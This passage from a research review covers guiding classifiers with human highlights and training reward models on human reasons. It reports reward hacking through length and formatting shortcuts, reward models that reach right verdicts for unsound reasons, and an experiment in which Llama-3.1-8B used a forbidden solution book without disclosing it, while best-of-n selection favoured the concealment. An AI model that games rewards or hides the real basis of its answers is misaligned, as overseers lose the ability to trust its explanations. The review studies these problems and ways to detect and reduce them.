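| Rollout, penalty | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
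| Input × gradient, penalty | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Attention, constraint | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, constraint | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input × gradient, constraint | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The rollout constraint lowered F1 on every dataset, including the unfamiliar ones where highlights were supposed to help. The input × gradient constraint lowered F1 even more on unfamiliar reviews, but it was also unstable. Only about one run in three both satisfied the constraint and learned the classification task.

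Sentiment words may still be good features. The rollout target gives equal scores to all the highlighted words in a review and zero to every other word. But a network needs some of those other words to interpret the highlighted ones, for example to tell whether "gripping" describes the film or what the reviewer had hoped for. The constraint may have prevented the network from combining words properly. Ferreira and colleagues ask how much agreement with the highlights is desirable and which parts of the network it should apply to.

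### Why ordinary guidance helped

The rollout penalty raised F1 on long film reviews from 91.0% to 92.7%, but hardly changed agreement with human highlights as measured by any of the attribution methods, including rollout itself. This is strong evidence against the standard explanation for the gains on unfamiliar text, which is that guided networks rely more on the words people consider important.

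The results of individual runs suggest another explanation. Much of the average gain came from fewer runs doing badly on unfamiliar reviews. The attention penalty cut the standard deviation on long film reviews from 4.4 to 2.4 points. The penalty may therefore make training more stable without changing what a good run learns. This would still be useful, because neither F1 on familiar reviews nor agreement with the highlights predicted which runs would do well elsewhere.

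The gain is also less certain than it looked. *ER-Test* found, over three runs, that guiding attention improved performance on long film reviews by over six points. With 15 runs, the improvement was 2.1 points, or about 1.6 standard errors. On Yelp, it was 0.7 points, or about 2.4 standard errors.

Some other results in *ER-Test* are also easier to understand if the penalty mainly stabilises training. Highlighting 5% of the training reviews, chosen because the ordinary network's strongest attributions for them were low, gave 96.5% accuracy on long film reviews. Highlighting 50% gave 93.5%, and highlighting all of them gave 95.5%. In the experiment on annotation time, 30 minutes spent highlighting 16 already labelled reviews improved the network about as much as 24 hours spent labelling 615 new ones. Sixteen highlighted reviews seem unlikely to teach a network much about which words express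 an opinion. Each setting was run only three times, so the uneven results could also be due to chance.

Testing shuffled highlights would help to separate these explanations, but Ferreira and colleagues did not report doing so. If a penalty with shuffled highlights also reduced the number of bad runs, the choice of words would matter little. Shuffled targets did harm in Stacey and colleagues' experiment, so the importance of word choice may differ between tasks. In natural language inference, guiding attention towards both sentences counteracts a specific shortcut, while the sentiment experiments had no known shortcut for the highlights to remove.

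Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pretrained network and one task. They think other tasks are unlikely to give different results, but the inference experiments are a reason to check. They also used attributions to infer how much the networks relied on particular words. A more direct test would be to delete the human-highlighted words from the input and compare how much the guided and ordinary networks' predictions change.

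### Choosing which highlights to use

Highlights might work better if researchers knew which ones contain useful information. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied this with reading-comprehension questions. In one example, a girl named Susan calls all her friends to invite them to a party, and the story says she has five. When BERT chose its own evidence, it wrongly rejected "5" as the number of people she called, but it accepted that answer when given only the human highlights. Over the whole dataset, replacing the full story with the highlights raised accuracy from 68% to 74%.

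BERT's advantage from reading only the highlights instead of the full story disappeared once Carton and colleagues had removed about 40% of the highlighted words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words had much less effect, so training that counts missing and extra words as equally bad is a poor fit. Given only the highlights, BERT answered 26% of the questions incorrectly, including some that it answered correctly from the full story.

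They used these findings to change the design in which a selector chooses words for a predictor. Their versions gave more weight to missed words, selected whole sentences, or marked words as important without hiding the rest. The table compares accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Reading comprehension | Fact-checking | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary selector, human highlights | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
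| Best modified version | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

The first two improvements over BERT were statistically significant, but the third was not. The last row is the best of 36 to 72 versions, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat. The best versions also let the predictor see the full text, so a selected passage may no longer contain everything the predictor used.

Carton and colleagues also tried ignoring highlights that, on their own, did not lead the predictor to the right answer. This made no significant difference on reading comprehension and lowered accuracy on the other two tasks. One possible reason is that it left too few highlights for training.

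Kamp and colleagues looked for a general rule by adding a top-layer attention penalty to four small networks: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. The last two read text from left to right, so each token can attend only to earlier ones. The six datasets, in 14 versions, covered sentiment, hate speech, argument detection, sentence pairs and two grammatical labelling tasks.

The penalty raised average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of network and task version, about as many as expected by chance. Only ten of those improvements, five of them with BERT, were consistent across repeated samples of the runs. Each combination had only three runs, and Kamp and colleagues mostly used default settings, so better tuning might have produced more gains. The clearest improvement was in BERT's detection of arguments on unfamiliar topics, where F1 was 14% higher than with ordinary training, compared with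 1% higher on familiar topics. The other three networks showed no such benefit on unfamiliar topics.

They expected highlights to help most when sufficiency was near zero or negative, meaning that the highlighted words alone supported the right label at least as well as the full text. They found no significant relationship across datasets. For individual texts, contrary to their expectation, the networks were often more accurate when sufficiency was high.

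Part of this follows from the formula. A sufficiency of 0.8 requires the network's confidence in the right label to be at least 0.8 on the full text, so its prediction must be right. A sufficiency of −0.8 requires that confidence to be at most 0.2, so the prediction must be wrong. Sufficiency therefore partly measures whether the network already classifies the text correctly, which makes it a poor guide to what the network could learn from a highlight. This may also help explain why filtering highlights by a similar test did not work for Carton and colleagues.

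On hate speech, Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results using every word that at least one annotator highlighted than using only the words they all highlighted. This agrees with the finding that missing words do more harm than extra ones. An annotator who highlights generously may be more useful for training than one who marks only the most obvious words.

The choice of network also matters in newer work. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, a related network, on 2,762 news sentences in which experts had highlighted the biased wording. With an attention penalty, the larger RoBERTa reached the highest macro F1, 0.863, but the other networks gained less or became slightly worse. No attribution method agreed best with the experts in every network.

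Chen and colleagues also tested the networks' attention heads by changing the networks' internal activity instead of relying on an attribution score. They hid the biased words, put back the outputs that a few heads had produced for the original sentence, and measured how much of the difference between predictions for biased and unbiased sentences this restored. The amount varied widely between networks, and larger ones did not always need more heads. But the predictions came from a simple classifier they had trained on each network's final vectors, so the heads that mattered to it may not be the ones the network's own output layer depends on.

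## Language models and reward models: supervising the reasons behind a judgement

A chatbot writes whole answers, and its developers can't list the right ones in advance. They often train a reward model to score answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has chosen the better one. If it scores the two answers r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function.

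If the preferred answers tend to be longer or have more bullet points, the reward model can learn to score answers by their length or formatting. This shortcut does more damage than one in a film-review classifier because the chatbot then trains on the scores. It learns to write long, bulleted answers whether or not they help, which researchers call reward hacking.

The intended feature here is a quality of the answer, such as accuracy or tact. A mask can't mark a missing fact, so the rationale is usually free text, which researchers need a way to turn into a training signal.

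### When a written reason helps

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three roles for an explanation. It can be a target that the model learns to generate, an input to the model, or a prior that makes some weights more plausible than others. Attribution priors and contrast examples have the third role. Earlier work that used free-text explanations as targets had not improved task performance, so Hase and Bansal tried them as inputs. Their model retrieves explanations of training examples and takes them as input alongside the new example.

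They first tested this on an artificial task, with explanations written by a program. Each example is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another. The first integer, the index, determines two pairs of numbers, and the second determines which pair to count. For example, index 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). If the next integer selects the first pair, the model has to compare how often 80 and 40 appear. The explanation lists the index and both pairs. With 5,000 training examples, accuracy was below 65% without explanations and above 98% when the model retrieved explanations. Without explanations, accuracy was only 87% even with ten times as many examples.

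But the explanations did not make the model rely on the relevant pair alone when the irrelevant pair always agreed with it in training. Accuracy was then only about 75% on test data where the two pairs were unrelated. A model that uses both pairs would score about this much, since it is right when they agree and has to guess when they don't. Unlike an attribution prior, an explanation used as an input leaves the loss unchanged, so a model that ignores it can fit the training data equally well.

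On three real datasets with human explanations, retrieval gave no significant improvement. Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one of six preconditions failed. The most basic is that the explanation must make some useful fact easier to infer than it is from the input alone. The other five concern retrieval:

- Some easily computed feature must link a new example to the right explanations. Removing the index lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%.
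- Explanations must be relevant to examples other than their own.
- The classifier must be able to learn how to interpret them.
- The classifier must work reasonably well before the retriever starts training.
- The retriever must also start from a reasonable level.

The experiments don't show which precondition failed on the real data.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model, to write a rationale and then an answer, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on answers alone. GPT-3.5 wrote the training rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Training on rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets overall.

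The content of the rationales seems to have caused the harm. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with a meaningless sequence of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training. They also examined 100 questions that only the answer-only model got right. The written reasoning was illogical in 57 of them and missed the point in 18. The rationale-trained model labelled a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference "business" instead of "science/technology" after reasoning about the company's decisions.

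Rationales helped most on difficult tasks. The researchers' fitted line implies that rationales stop helping once answer-only accuracy reaches about 84%. This figure comes from correcting the sign of the slope in the published formula, which as printed predicts a gain on every task. Rationales also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy on 12 of the 18 datasets, including some where accuracy fell.

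### Rewarding reasons that match people's

Fine-tuning a model on a rationale trains it to reproduce the rationale's wording. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a model for making the same points as a person. The models it trains are generative reward models, language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two answers.

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared two answers and explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, leaving out repetition and vague remarks. The benchmark keeps comparisons with three to seven points. The model under test lists five reasons, and another language model gives each pairing of human point i with model reason j a score s_ij from 0 to 1. A human point can match only one model reason, and vice versa. Rationale consistency is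 the best total score under this rule, divided by the number of human points and averaged over N comparisons:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Here R_h is the set of human points and π is a way of pairing them with the model's reasons. Without the one-to-one rule, a broad reason such as "B follows the instructions better" might match every point.

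In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The expert preferred answer B, noting that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the character limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The reasons from o3 matched three of the expert's four points, for a score of 0.75, while those from o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which labelled the advertisements as under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

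Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4. The measure seems fairly stable. Two matching models gave almost the same scores, and the ranking of models was similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons labelled by other annotators.

To use the measure in training, they multiply a reward for the reasons by a reward for the verdict:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)}{|R_h|} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

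𝕀(k) is 1 if the model's kth reason matches a human point, and P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match. R_outcome is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four human points and the model's first and third reasons match. The reward for a right verdict is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the first and second reasons matched instead, it would be 0.5, so the reward is higher when the matching reasons come first. It does little to discourage padding, since extra reasons at the end of the list barely lower it.

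The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, once with this reward and once with R_outcome alone. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are separate tests of whether a model picks the better answer.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
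| RM-Bench accuracy, 14B model | – | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, 30B model | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 14B model | – | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 30B model | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under this training, but fell to almost zero when the reward also covered the reasons. Both models earned nearly the same reward for verdicts during training, so the verdicts alone would not have revealed the difference in their reasons.

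The rise in rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 is unsurprising, because training rewards it directly. The gains on the two separate tests are better evidence that the models learned something useful from the human reasons. Training with reasons taken from other comparisons would show how much of the gain depends on the reasons' content.

The reward also improved the chatbots trained with it. On a test of creative writing, a chatbot scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the verdict-only reward model, and 69.1% after training with the one trained on reasons. On difficult general prompts, it scored 19.1% with the verdict-only model and 21.2% with the one trained on reasons, with overlapping confidence intervals.

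Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals, and these experiments don't show pretence. Rationale consistency measures plausibility.

### Counting right verdicts with unsound reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It measures spurious correctness, the share of a model's right verdicts whose reasons miss the main point of a reference rationale. In the paper's example, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. The reference rationale favours the more sympathetic answer, and a reward model chooses the same answer because it has bullet points. R-Align gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the reasons pass the test, and 0 otherwise, whereas Wang and colleagues' method would give partial credit to a judge who found two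 of four points.

Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the reference rationales. For HelpSteer3, it combined the human reviews into one reference per comparison. For the other datasets, it was given the better answer in each comparison and wrote a reason why it was better. It also checked the reasons on the benchmarks, and Lai and colleagues validated its checks against human annotators. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper open model, checked the reasons during training.

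The rate of spurious correctness explained a difference between two reward models that verdict accuracy did not show. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B gave the right verdict on 74.7% and 74.1% of the HelpSteer3 comparisons, but their rates of spurious correctness were 59.0% and 40.0%. When each was used to train a chatbot, both chatbots' rewards rose steadily. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

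The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3. The last column gives a smaller chatbot's average score on eight tests after training with each reward model. The chatbot scored 53.9 before this training.

| Reward model's training | Right verdict | Unsound reasons, among right verdicts | Right verdict and sound reasons | Chatbot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
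| Verdict reward only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that verdict-only training can degrade reasons. But in the 8B model, verdict-only training slightly lowered spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%. R-Align lowered it to 34.6%, and the chatbot's average score was again higher than with verdict-only training, although its score on a test of following instructions fell from 32.0 before training to 26.9 with R-Align.

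Across the reward models compared, the share of correct verdicts with sound reasons on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.95 with the chatbot's average score, while verdict accuracy correlated at 0.37. The difference is large, but it comes from a handful of models, several of them closely related.

Using the same model to write the reference reasons and to check answers against them is also a problem. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other two datasets, but it was checking its own reasons against references it had written. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have more than one good reason, but they argue that strong models agree with the references often enough for the reasons to be fairly objective. Strong models might also agree because their training was similar.

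### Pairs that isolate one quality

Reward models that output only a score have no written reasons to check. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) put the reasons into the training pairs instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. People neither choose the qualities nor write the new answers. The method resembles contrast examples, except that it changes a quality of the answer rather than deleting a phrase.

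For example, suppose a reward model scores answers to a question about boiling an egg until the yolk sets. Its score is w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × formatting, where each feature is 0 or 1. In the original data, the better answer is always both accurate and bulleted, so the weights (0, 2) and (2, 0) fit equally well, as in the two-feature example.

The first new pair contains "boil it for ten minutes" and "boil it for two minutes", both in the same format. The label marks the first as better, and the loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in score. With weights (0, 2), Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With (2, 0), Δ is 2 and the loss is 0.13.

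The second pair gives the ten-minute advice once as a sentence and once as a bullet point. Its label is a tie, with the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest when the scores are equal. It is 1.13 for the weights (0, 2) and 0.69 for (2, 0). Both new pairs therefore favour accuracy over formatting.

Making a tie like this requires a rewrite that keeps the content of the better answer and the surface features of the worse one, which is hard to do exactly. The main version of the method avoids this by placing two existing answers under an unrelated question. If the question is why the sky is blue, neither piece of advice about eggs is any use, so the reward model shouldn't prefer one for its length or formatting. This method doesn't require knowing in advance which surface features the reward model might exploit.

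Gemma-2-9B, used as the reward model, reached 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preferences, with ordinary training and 87.8% with the new pairs. RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, reached 82.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the new pairs beat RRM by only 1.1 points. Part of the benefit may come from what the model writing the pairs knows. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote them, accuracy was 85.2%, still above RRM.

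Srivastava and colleagues also tested the reward models on answers altered in ways that should not affect their quality, such as paraphrasing. The new method was more accurate than the earlier ones, but its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to ordinary answers, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of its advantage on the altered answers therefore came from its higher accuracy on ordinary ones. Ties with matched content did better on this test than ties under unrelated questions, but worse on RewardBench.

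### Removing a concept from the training signal

Both kinds of pair depend on a model naming the right qualities. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examine the preference data to find what a model would learn from it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A program compares how active these features are in preferred and rejected answers. A person can then inspect the largest differences and decide which concepts the model should not learn, which supplies human knowledge without a written rationale.

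For Dolci, a public preference dataset, the predicted changes closely matched the changes after training (R² = 0.9). The search also found that some of the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests.

One way to remove a concept is to subtract its score s from the reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

Suppose two answers have rewards of 3.0 and 2.5, and flattery scores of 0.8 and 0.1. Subtracting the flattery scores, weighted by λ = 1, gives adjusted rewards of 2.2 and 2.4, so the less flattering answer ranks higher. Other methods filter the data or add a concept's direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that the model doesn't have to learn the concept to fit the preferences. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a related method from 2025, removes the concept's internal representation while the model trains.

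Subtracting from the reward worked best for safety. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Adding a refusal direction while training on preferred answers worked less well, and after training, the direction had less effect on the model. The model had apparently learned to bypass the intervention, much as sentiment classifiers can match highlights without relying on them.

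Concepts were also hard to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, such as emoji and tables, usually became less common too. They then tried to remove four narrow behaviours, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links in answers on sensitive topics. All four declined on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant.

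### Is the stated reason the operative one?

A reward model usually receives only a chatbot's text, so it can't detect whether a stated reason produced the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show how it can therefore reward concealment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. Replacing the relevant solution with an unrelated one lowered accuracy by 18.1 points, so the model had been using it. But its explanations rarely mentioned the book.

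The researchers then sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Compared with taking a single response, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model gave high scores to correct answers, but lower scores to those that mentioned breaking the instruction.

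To fix this, Ferreira and colleagues run each problem again without the solution. If the answer was right with the solution and wrong without it, a program adds a sentence to the response to disclose that the model used the solution, and the reward model scores the longer text. In the 16-response test, this closed 41% of the accuracy gap between the model with the solution and the model without it. In a second task, where the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a person's job, the same method closed 71% of the gap in stereotyped answers.

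The table shows results after training the chatbot on the reward model's preferences. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the forbidden cue changed the answer to the one the cue suggested and the explanation did not mention this influence.

| Training | Unfaithful explanations, mathematics | Unfaithful explanations, pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
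| Reward model with added admissions | 23.6% | 12.3% |

These figures come from the larger of two reward models. With the smaller one, ordinary training barely changed either rate, but the added admissions still lowered both, to 22.8% and 7.4%. The improvement in mathematics is small in either case. To use the method, developers must also know the forbidden cue and be able to remove it cleanly. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two controlled settings.

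The same doubt applies to the reasons that reward models write. Neither Wang and colleagues' reward nor R-Align's checks whether a reason produced the verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. A more direct test would change the answer being judged. If a reward model's stated reason for rejecting an advertisement is that it exceeds 100 characters, shortening the advertisement to 90 should make the model less likely to reject it.
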